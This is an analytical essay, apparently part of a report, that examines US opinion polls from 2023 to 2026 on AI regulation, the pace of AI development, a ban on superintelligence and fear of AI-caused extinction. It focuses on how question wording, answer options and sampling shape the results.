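Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,562 adults on 3–7 April 2025, using randomly dialled numbers and live interviewers. It found that 69% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, while 15% thought it was. Respondents also said, by 73% to 13%, that businesses were not open enough about their use of AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that the share who wanted the government to do more had risen to 74%.

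These respondents were probably not thinking about superintelligence. The interviewers described AI as technology that lets computers do things people typically do, such as creating text and images or making decisions, and asked about regulating its *use*. Other answers from the 2025 survey suggest which uses people wanted regulated: 71% were uncomfortable with AI screening health insurance claims, 64% were uncomfortable with AI screening job applications, and 86% were concerned about political leaders using AI to spread fake or misleading information.

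In Pew's August 2024 survey, about six in ten adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, including 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans. Majorities also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (62%) or in American companies to develop and use it responsibly (59%).

Specialists gave similar answers. When Pew Research Center put the same questions to 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them, 56% worried about too little regulation. Ignorance of the technology therefore can't fully explain the public's wish for more regulation. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities distrusted the industry, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

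Pew repeated the confidence questions in February 2026. Distrust of companies was unchanged at 59%, and distrust of the government had risen to 67%. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) shows that this small rise combined large, opposite shifts in the two parties. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second, so people were probably judging the administration as well as its ability to regulate AI. Answers about whether the government is "doing enough" may be affected in the same way.

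*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports on a survey from February and March 2026 that included a middle answer. In that survey, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said "too little". Some of the demand for regulation thus comes from people who are optimistic about AI and have little reason to want it stopped.

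Support was lower when pollsters gave a reason for each side. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in August 2026, 59% said AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. When Fox News asked about urgency in May, a larger share (77% of voters) considered it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). The question didn't measure what they wanted done, because a voter who wanted Congress to override state AI laws could also have called the matter urgent.

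### After hearing both sides

Most poll respondents answer within seconds and may never have heard the case against a proposal. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to correct for this. In its survey of 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025, respondents read a briefing on each proposal and arguments for and against it, judged how convincing the arguments were, and then gave their own view. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the text to make sure it was accurate and balanced and gave the strongest arguments available.

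The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the results. These are the proposals closest to restricting advanced AI:

| Proposal | In favour, 2024 | In favour, 2025 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before decision-making AI goes into use | 81% | 79% | 84% | 81% |
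| Government audits of such AI once in use, with power to require fixes | 77% | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Disclosure to the government, on request, of how companies trained it | 72% | 74% | 77% | 76% |
| Treaty banning development of lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 75% | 77% |

Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against regulating decision-making AI convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found each argument in favour convincing. More than half must have found at least one argument on each side convincing, but nearly four in five still supported the test. This is better evidence of considered support than quick agreement with a one-sided statement.

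The test resembles the requirement in several sponsored polls that developers prove an AI system safe before releasing it, but its purpose is narrower. It would check for illegal conduct, bias and security weaknesses in programs that make decisions about people in areas such as health care, banking, hiring and criminal justice. It would not limit how capable an AI could be.

Of the four proposals, the weapons treaty is the most similar to a ban on superintelligence. It would forbid the development of a kind of AI, and an international agency would enforce it. One argument for it was that the risk of such weapons getting out of control is too high. But the 74% support for the treaty can't be taken as a measure of support for a superintelligence ban. Lethal autonomous weapons fire on targets without human control, so banning them would not take away anything most people value, whereas two-thirds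 of Bryson Gillette's respondents saw scientific progress as a good reason to build superhuman AI. Support for the treaty also fell by seven points from 2024, the largest change the program reported for any of its AI proposals.

The method has its own limits. The program recruited respondents from several opt-in panels, and only 7.9% of the people it approached took part. The results also describe what Americans might think after a careful briefing, which most will never get, so they are better evidence of whether support would survive a debate than of what the public ordinarily thinks.

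### Is AI moving too fast?

By 2026 several pollsters were asking Americans, in nearly the same way, whether the pace of AI was too fast, about right or too slow.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, registered voters | January | 6 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 6% | Few |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
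| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | None |
| Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The May and June figures come from YouGov polls taken three weeks apart. YouGov polls regularly for *The Economist*. AP-NORC is a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) report the AP-NORC results.

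The six-point drop in concern between the two YouGov polls, taken three weeks apart, is more likely due to the answer options than to a change in opinion. The May percentages add up to 100, so respondents apparently had no "not sure" option, while the later figures leave out 12% who were presumably unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 71% said "too fast" in the first poll and 74% in the second.

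The same adjustment reveals a difference between two results that look identical. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, and 75% of the rest thought AI was advancing too quickly. Almost everyone in AP-NORC's survey took a position, so its adjusted figure is 65%. The difference may mean that opinion softened between February and September. It may also mean that people who would have told Pew they weren't sure told AP-NORC that the pace was about right, since a middle answer is comfortable for someone with no firm view.

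Very few people in any of the polls thought AI was moving too slowly, but more did in the AP-NORC and Fox News surveys. Both pollsters asked about AI in the United States, which may have brought competition with other countries to mind. Fox News also asked about the *use* of AI, according to its *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, while AP-NORC asked about its development. An office worker tired of new software could say the use of AI is moving too fast without having any opinion about its development.

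Party differences were modest in the YouGov polls. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said "too fast", and in the later poll 71% and 66% did. In September, AP-NORC found a much wider gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. By then, President Trump had argued against slowing down because China would gain an advantage, and some Republicans may have followed his lead. Still, around 8 in 10 adults, with similar shares in both parties, told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

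In March 2026, 51% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Someone pleased with the progress could have given that answer, so the result does not show that people want AI to slow down.

### The questions closest to a ban

CBS News came closest to asking about a ban on AI development. The main finding of its September 2026 poll, reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, was that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The question was about AI development in general, so someone who wanted better medical software but no superintelligence would reasonably have chosen to slow down.

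The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans about the morality of creating AI. It found that 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. The university described opinion as divided, with a slight preference for pursuing the benefits. Because survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are given, disagreement at that level suggests that many Americans reject a blanket objection to AI, though an objection to superintelligence would be much narrower.

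YouGov's poll of 29 May–1 June did mention superintelligence, asking about Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds it. But someone who rejects that prediction might still favour a ban because they worry about unemployment or concentrated power.

Two more polls from the autumn of 2026 dealt more directly with superintelligence but can't be counted as independent. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill in Congress that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The headline gives no pollster or sponsor, and the single figure for the whole bill doesn't show how many people would support the ban without the pause. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Bryson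 Gillette, the firm that polled for the Future of Life Institute in 2025, appears to have conducted that study.

None of the independent surveys described here included a direct question about banning superintelligence, though others may have. For now, the claim that most of the public wants a ban rests largely on polls by organisations that favour restrictions.

### Why "too fast" and "more rules" do not amount to a ban

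"Too fast" is a judgement about speed, whereas a ban on superintelligence would limit what AI may become. Someone who would welcome superintelligence in thirty years but not in five thinks AI is moving too fast, but would oppose a permanent ban. Someone else may support a ban on superintelligence but be happy for ordinary AI to improve as quickly as companies can manage, and might well tell a pollster that the pace is about right.

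Regulation usually lets an activity continue under conditions. Some people who want more regulation of AI would accept a ban as its strictest form, while others want rules so that they can use AI with less worry. Pollsters can tell these groups apart only if they offer both regulation and a ban as options at once.

In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked how the federal government should treat AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements. It found that 38% wanted to ban them, 45% wanted only to require disclosure, and 11% wanted no regulation. If the poll had asked only whether the government should regulate such material, it might have found 83% in favor, even though fewer than half of those people wanted a ban.

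In the Maryland survey, by comparison, respondents considered proposals about deepfakes one at a time. 80% favoured prohibiting deepfakes in campaign advertisements and 80% favoured labelling all publicly shared deepfakes, so at least 60% supported both. The two surveys also covered different subjects, since deepfakes show things that never happened and AI-generated images need not deceive anyone. Still, the contrast fits the AI Policy Institute's polls, where support for a ban shrank when mandatory safety rules were the alternative.

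General worry about AI is no better as a proxy for support for a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 21% chose the ban over safety rules. At least 35% of all voters were concerned and did not choose the ban. The institute had some interest in showing that rules were more popular than a ban, but this calculation does not depend on how it interpreted the results.

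The majorities in these polls probably include many people who want superintelligence banned, along with people who would be satisfied by a slower pace or an independent safety test. Someone who wanted all work on superintelligence to end could only answer "too fast" when YouGov, Pew or AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI, and would also have told Quinnipiac that the government was doing too little.

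## How many people fear extinction, by type of question

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence often argue that it could kill everyone. The share of people who report that fear in polls varies greatly with the question. In 2025, YouGov alone produced American figures ranging from about one in six to more than half, in surveys about ten weeks apart.

### Three YouGov surveys

In late June, 43% of adult citizens told YouGov they were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. In mid-August, 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence" when YouGov asked for up to three likely causes of human extinction. In late October, 53% of adults in a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey said AI was likely to destroy humanity.

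| | June | August | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field dates | 27–30 June | 14–16 August | 23–27 October |
| Sample | 1,112 adult citizens | 1,128 adult citizens | 1,770 adults |
| Margin of error | about ±4 | ±3.8 | ±3.1 |
| What YouGov asked | How concerned people were about the "possibility" of AI ending the human race | Which threats are "the most likely to cause human extinction" | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at "some point in the future" |
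| How people could answer | Degrees of concern | Up to three of eleven named threats, "other" or "don't know" | Very, somewhat, not very or not at all likely |
| Result for AI | 43% (16% very concerned, 27% somewhat) | 16% | 53% (20% very likely, 34% somewhat) |
| Don't know | Not given in YouGov's article | 10% | Not offered |

(The October figures add up to 54% because of rounding.)

These differences must come mainly from the questions. They are too large to be due to chance, since even the smallest, between June and October, is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 5. A change of opinion can't explain most of them either, because fear of AI would have had to fall by 27 points in seven weeks and then rise by 37 points in ten weeks. Some of the rise from June to October could be real, because *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September and the Statement on Superintelligence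 came out the day before the October interviews began.

YouGov did not randomly assign the three questions to different parts of one sample, as a split-sample test would. The explanations for the gaps are therefore inferences, and some have better support than others.

### What people mean by "concerned"

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may still be very concerned because the loss would be total, just as a homeowner can be concerned about fire while thinking it very unlikely that the house will burn down. Someone else may put the chance at 30% but rarely think about it, and tell a pollster that they are not very concerned.

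YouGov found that 18% of Americans were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, pointed out in April 2023 that respondents could have been reporting how probable they thought this outcome was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or some mixture of these. The 43% from June 2025 is ambiguous in the same way, so it cannot be read as the share of Americans who expect extinction or the share who feel anxious about it.

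To separate these meanings, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults through the online platform Prolific and statistically adjusted their answers to represent the population. In one question, it asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.

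That question covered every kind of harm from AI, yet about 28% worried at least a fair amount, compared with the 46% who had told YouGov they were concerned about extinction. Differences in the surveys' samples and scales may explain part of the gap. Still, it suggests that many people who say they are concerned about extinction when a pollster brings it up do not worry much about AI from day to day.

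Rethink Priorities also found that daily worry was much more common among people who expected AI to do more harm than good. This link was stronger than the one between daily worry and expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that this may be because people can picture losing a job more easily than the end of the species.

In June 2025, most of the 43% of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race were only "somewhat" concerned, a mild answer that is easy to give. Only 16% were very concerned, while YouGov found 63% very concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes, 50% about growing dependence on technology and 46% about a decline in face-to-face contact.

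Concern is higher among people who feel well informed. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports on a YouGov survey from late 2024 in which 36% of adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, rising to 49% among those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, people who claimed expert knowledge were more favourable to superhuman AI than others were. The two results seem to conflict, but someone can want a technology built and still be concerned about its consequences. Age may also be involved. In August 2025, 34% of adults under 30 told YouGov they understood a great deal about what AI is, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also more likely to name AI as a cause of extinction (21% against 11%).

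### Choosing from a list of threats

The August question produced the lowest of the three figures because people had to compare AI with other dangers.

| Most likely causes of human extinction, August 2025 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
| Global warming or climate change | 34% |
| A pandemic | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% |
| Robots or artificial intelligence | 16% |
| A volcano, tsunami or other extreme seismic event | 15% |
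| Religious apocalypse | 12% |
| Loss of the bees | 11% |
| Solar flare | 7% |
| Zombies | 3% |
| Invasion by aliens | 2% |
| Other | 5% |
| Don't know | 10% |

None of these percentages measures how many people think extinction is likely, because someone who considers it almost impossible could still choose nuclear war as the least implausible cause. The 55% therefore does not show that most Americans expect a nuclear war to kill everyone, and the 16% may include people who think AI is very unlikely to do so.

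The limit of three choices can explain only part of why just 16% of respondents chose AI. The percentages for all the threats, including "other", add up to 208, and 90% of respondents chose at least one, so those who answered picked about 2.3 threats each. For the average to be that low, at least 30% of the whole sample must have chosen only one or two. Even if everyone who chose AI was in that group, about 15% or more of the sample had a choice left and did not use it on AI.

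Some of these people probably took "most likely" literally. Someone who thinks AI might well end the human race, but that nuclear war is likelier, could accurately choose only nuclear war. The categories also overlap. Someone who expects AI to start a nuclear war might choose either category, and so might someone who fears a disease designed by AI, like the biological weapon in the darker ending of *AI 2027*. Respondents may also have associated "robots" with science fiction because the list included zombies and aliens, though the survey didn't include a test of this.

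The results by party show how one threat can draw choices away from another. Climate change was chosen by 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans, so Republicans had more choices left for other threats. AI was chosen by 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats. That gap is within the margin of error for groups of this size, but Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in 2023, when 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats named AI. It observed that some Republicans who did not choose climate change seemed to have chosen AI instead. A Democrat and a Republican who fear AI equally could therefore answer differently because they disagree about climate change.

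AI's share is likely to be smaller when people can choose fewer threats. Rethink Priorities let people choose only one, from a shorter list, and estimated that 4% of adults would name AI, 8% a pandemic and 42% nuclear war. In the same period, YouGov asked people to rate each cause separately, so they could call any number of them likely. In that survey, 17% said AI was very likely to cause extinction and 27% said somewhat likely. AI ranked below nuclear war and asteroids in all three surveys, although its percentage was 4%, 16% or 44% depending on how many threats people could choose. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages, and it shows that Americans, on the whole, do not regard AI as the leading threat to human existence.

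### "Likely" at some point in the future

The October Yahoo/YouGov survey has the highest figure and the clearest signs that people were answering loosely. It asked about five predictions in one question and listed the destruction of humanity last.

| Prediction about AI | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely | Total unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% | 39% |
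| It will be able to do any intellectual task that people can | 22% | 42% | 64% | 36% |
| It will become advanced enough to help cure cancer or stop climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| It will become too advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% | 37% |
| It will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% | 47% |

A majority called each prediction likely, including predictions that are hard to reconcile. Since 61% thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence and 63% thought it would probably become too intellectually advanced for people to control, at least 24% said both. By the same arithmetic, at least 14% thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence and would probably destroy humanity.

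Someone could sensibly hold the second pair of beliefs, because AI would not need to be cleverer than people to destroy them if a government put it in charge of nuclear weapons or a terrorist used it to make a disease. People who had this in mind were worried about a real danger, but a ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent a different one. Only 39% of the sample thought AI was unlikely to stay below human intelligence, so at most 39% can have agreed with campaigners that AI will probably both surpass humanity and destroy it, and the true share could be much smaller.

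The first prediction joined two claims, that AI "will continue to improve" and that it "will never surpass human intelligence". Respondents thinking mainly of the first claim, which hardly anyone would dispute, may have answered "likely" without meaning to endorse the second. The 61% is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many people doubt that superintelligence is possible. In 2023, when Rethink Priorities asked directly whether AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, an estimated 67% thought this at least moderately likely.

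The contradictions may also come from the phrase "somewhat likely", which has no fixed meaning. If it means a better than even chance, respondents contradict themselves when they apply it both to AI never surpassing human intelligence and to AI becoming too intelligent to control. If it means something like a 30% chance, there is no contradiction, but then the 53% includes many people who think humanity will probably survive, because most of the "likely" answers about destroying humanity were "somewhat likely".

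Just before asking for the predictions, Yahoo/YouGov asked the same people whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative. 47% said mostly negative, 10% mostly positive and 29% equally positive and negative, while 13% were not sure. More people called it likely that AI would destroy humanity than expected its effect to be mostly negative. At least 6% of adults therefore called destruction likely without expecting a mostly negative effect, and they cannot have been making a firm forecast that everyone would die.

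The lack of a "not sure" option pushed the figure up. If the 13% who were unsure about AI's effect on humanity had also answered "not sure" about its destruction, and had come in equal proportion from both sides, the 53% would have fallen to about 46%, close to the June result for concern. In YouGov's spring 2023 results, 46% were concerned about extinction and 44% called it likely, so asking about likelihood instead of concern does not necessarily give a higher number. The 10-point gap in 2025 may be due more to the missing option, or to events in the autumn, than to the word "likely".

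### Adding a date

Yahoo/YouGov set no time limit, and a small risk can become a large one if it continues for long enough. If the chance of AI destroying humanity is p in any given year, and stays the same from year to year, the chance that it happens within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^t.

If the chance of extinction is 0.5% a year, the total risk is about 5% over 10 years, 22% over 50 years and 63% over 200 years. Someone who accepted these numbers could consistently call extinction "likely" at some point and "not at all likely" in the next decade. Few respondents will have done this calculation, but many may have been thinking of a distant century.

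Rethink Priorities added time limits in its 2023 survey for this reason. It estimated that 9% of American adults thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. For both periods the most common answer was "not at all likely". Shortly before, YouGov had found 44% with its question that set no time limit.

| Question in 2023 | Time limit | Result |
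|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI very or somewhat likely to cause extinction | None | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities: at least moderately likely | 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities: at least moderately likely | 10 years | 9% |

The comparison between the two periods is more reliable, because Rethink Priorities used the same sample and scale for both. The drop from 44% to 22% combines the effects of the date and of different answer options. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" as an answer, so people with a small but real fear could choose that instead of "somewhat likely".

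People might also hide their views about extinction for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of the public thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, somewhat above the 9% who gave that answer themselves. The gap could mean that some people played down their own fears or, equally, that people overestimate how worried others are. Rethink Priorities said it could not tell which from its data.

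Survey questions about extinction by a specific date are hard to find after 2023. Pew's 20-year question and the Future of Life Institute's question about percentage chances both asked about harm to people, which need not mean extinction. None of the 2025 and 2026 surveys described here asked the public how likely AI was to cause extinction by a stated date, although the campaigns of 2025 made claims about timing. *AI 2027* described humanity dying within a few years. The 53% in the October survey doesn't measure how many people found that timeline believable.

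In September 2026 the news organisation Politico published a poll that asked about degrees of risk. About two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, presumably meaning at least a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Other headlines used stronger language, including Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), which appears to describe the same poll, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). But people can judge a risk to be moderate without being terrified of it.

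### What people mention without a prompt

All of these pollsters mentioned extinction to respondents. In June 2025, two weeks before YouGov found 43% concerned, Pew instead let people describe the dangers of AI in their own words. It first asked its 5,023 panellists to rate AI's risks for society, and 57% rated them high or very high. It then asked half the sample to explain a high rating. Pew Research Center (2025) sorted the replies of 1,515 people into categories, and a reply could go in more than one.

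| Main reason for rating AI's risks high | Share |
|---|---|
| Weakens human abilities and connections | 27% |
| Makes information less accurate or harder to trust | 18% |
| Human control of AI | 17% |
| People will use AI for bad purposes, such as scams | 11% |
| Job loss | 9% |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% |
| Safety, privacy or cybersecurity | 5% |
| No answer | 16% |

Extinction was not among the categories. The nearest was "AI taking over", with 9% of the replies. Another 8% were about having no control over AI, bringing the total about human control to 17%. Only people who rated the risks high could give these reasons, so the 9% is about 5% of all adults, and the 17% is about 10%.

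These figures could overstate or understate worry about extinction. "Taking over" might mean killing everyone, but it might also mean taking over people's work or making too many of their decisions. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the control category with a reply from a man in his sixties who thought society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI". He predicted upheaval in everyone's lives but did not mention anyone dying. But some people who fear extinction may have been among the 16% who wrote nothing, and Pew did not ask people who rated the risks as medium to explain why.

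Pew also asked for the *main* reason, so someone who worried first about children no longer learning to think, and second about extinction, might mention only the first. One concern can therefore displace another, as it can when people choose from a list. But unlike a list, an open question doesn't remind people of threats they would not have thought of, which is probably why the figure is so low. Even if everyone in the control category had extinction in mind, they would be less than a quarter of the number who told YouGov in the same month that they were concerned about it.

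This gap helps explain why Pew keeps technical terms out of its questions. A pollster who asks about superintelligence or loss of control has to explain those terms first, so many respondents will be reacting to an explanation they read seconds earlier. Rethink Priorities had a similar worry about its own survey and said pollsters needed to make sure they were collecting "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions".

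But Pew's survey never mentions extinction, so it can't show how people would respond if extinction became a subject of political debate. By the autumn of 2025, campaigners were trying to make that happen. Pew's open question shows what was already on people's minds, and YouGov's direct questions show how people react when someone raises the possibility, so a campaigner planning to raise it would have reason to care about both.

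### Belief and political priority

People who think AI will probably end humanity may still consider other issues more important. *The Argument*, an American magazine that runs its own polls, asked about extinction and political priorities in one survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

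Voters who said that AI would probably wipe out the human race were hardly more likely than other voters to rank it among their top two issues. About 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two (27% minus 25%), which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. The other 4 points come from the remaining 73% of voters, about 5% of whom ranked AI that highly. The numbers are rounded and the first group is small, so the difference between 7% and 5% may be due to chance.

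One explanation is that they did not really believe it. People who sincerely thought that everyone they knew was likely to die would presumably put that ahead of most other issues. Another is that they believed it but saw no connection with their vote, either because they expected extinction to be far off or because no party offered to prevent it. Jain, who directs political data at *The Argument*, thinks the danger will remain theoretical for voters until they see an effect on their own lives.

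*The Argument* offers some evidence for this in its results on automation. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This is consistent with people wanting protection once a threat is close, but these are only two industries, and voters might want to protect them for other reasons. Jain also compared AI with abortion. Polls before 2022 did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had guaranteed abortion rights, would hurt Republicans, and opinion moved sharply once it was overturned. On this view, AI's low priority today is a poor guide to how voters would behave after an AI disaster.

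The headline's "don't care" overstates the result. Naming two top issues is another way of choosing from a list, and a voter who cares a good deal about AI may care more about the cost of living and health care. The 6% measures how many people put AI above nearly everything else, so the remaining 94% are not necessarily indifferent.

The 27% is about half of what Yahoo/YouGov had found seven months earlier with another question about likelihood. Belief in extinction is unlikely to have halved in that time, so differences between the polls may explain the gap. *The Argument* surveyed registered voters instead of all adults. It also asked about humanity going "extinct", which is narrower than being "destroyed", because a society that collapsed with many survivors could in one sense be called destroyed. An option to say "not sure" could also have lowered the figure, but Jain's article does not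 print the question or the answer options.

Pew's open question is the closest thing to a measure of salience from 2025. About 5% of adults volunteered that AI might take over, similar to the 6% in *The Argument*'s poll. The two figures measure different things, but neither suggests that much of the public was thinking about extinction before a pollster mentioned it.

### Quinnipiac's question about human survival

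On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University reported that 73% of American adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", the highest figure for extinction worry in any of these surveys. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

By then fear of AI may well have grown, and Quinnipiac noted that its poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents. But the wording also made concern very easy to express. YouGov asks about the possibility that AI *will* cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially threaten* human survival, and something can threaten survival without ending it. A respondent who thought extinction extremely unlikely could still say they were somewhat concerned that a future system might pose a threat. Like YouGov's question, Quinnipiac's also used the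 ambiguous word "concern", so both that word and "could potentially" allowed people to express concern about something they thought improbable.

A YouGov result from the same month suggests that this made a difference. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. Both shares are well below Quinnipiac's 73%, and moderates would have had to be far more worried than liberals for YouGov's overall figure to match it. The two organisations also recruit respondents differently, so wording may not be the only reason for the gap.

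The 73% who were concerned about human survival is close to the share concerned about AI in general. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 80% of the 1,397 adults in an earlier Quinnipiac poll, in March 2026, were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Quinnipiac found little change between the two polls on at least one related question, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives (53%). It seems likelier that many people used the survival question to express general disapproval of AI, as they would have with any other serious-sounding danger, than that most people who dislike AI fear for the species.

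Quinnipiac next asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were chosen by 52% and the agents by 33%, while 2% volunteered that there would be no harm and 12% had no opinion. At least 40% of adults must therefore have been concerned about human survival without being more concerned about AI acting by itself than about people misusing it. The extinction campaigns of 2025 were mainly about AI acting by itself. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill people regardless of who built it or what they wanted, which is a different fear from that of a dictator or criminal with a powerful tool.

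Most of those who were concerned did not want AI development to stop. Quinnipiac offered four positions on what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent of adults said the companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. Even if all of the 30% were concerned about human survival, another 43% of adults were concerned about it and chose something milder.

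## Randomised tests of question wording

In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans the same question in two polls and got different results. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on certain large-scale AI systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 69% in a poll of 20,810 adults, and 61% among people who read the same wording in a second poll on 7–11 April.

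### Why comparing two polls cannot isolate wording

Wording can't explain that eight-point gap, but several other differences between the polls might. The first poll took place shortly after the letter came out, when it was still news, and covered all adults, while the second covered only adult citizens. Before this question, the first poll asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and the second asked about threats to the human race. Only about a third of the second poll's 1,000 respondents read this version of the question, so chance alone could account for around 5 points.

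Polls with similar wording often produce very different results. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked a very similar question three months later and found 70% in favour. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven repeated an Ipsos question about whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos had found Americans almost evenly divided, 42% to 41%. In Second Raven's poll of 500 adults in October 2025, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed.

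These pairs of polls had gaps between their results even though the wording was the same, so a gap between separate polls may not be due to wording. This also applies to YouGov's 2025 figures of 43%, 16% and 53% for fear of extinction, which came from three separate surveys.

A split-sample test randomly assigns each respondent one version of a question. The groups answer on the same days, after the same earlier questions, and differ in age, politics and everything else only by chance. The margin of error on the difference between two groups is calculated the same way as the margin on a change between two surveys.

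Random assignment doesn't make an opt-in panel representative. If its members like AI more than the public does, measured support for a pause will be too low in every group. But the difference between the groups will still be a fair estimate of how the wording affected the panel's members.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have mostly varied what people read before a question or what a policy contains. They have not tested the wording of a superintelligence ban. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, reduced support for regulation and increased support for government subsidies to adopt AI. One-sided information can therefore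 change answers about policy, which is a reason for caution about polls that list AI's dangers before asking about a ban. However, an argument about energy use may not affect answers in the same way as one about extinction.

The wording of such background material may matter too. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment on language that makes AI sound human. Participants gave their views before and after reading a packet of material about AI's risks. Asking people twice makes small changes easier to detect, because each person's starting opinion is known, but people may remember their first answer and stick to it to seem consistent.

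Question order may also influence answers, so Pew varied it in June 2025. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025), a random part of the panel rated AI's benefits before its risks, and the rest did the reverse. Pew also rotated the order of "more excited than concerned" and "more concerned than excited". This prevents the order from favouring one side, but the published percentages combine all the orders and so don't show how much it mattered. A researcher could work this out from Pew's data, which include the order each person saw. Pew also split the panel randomly into two halves, but it did so to shorten the interview by asking each half different questions, such as why people rated the benefits or the risks high, and not to test wording.

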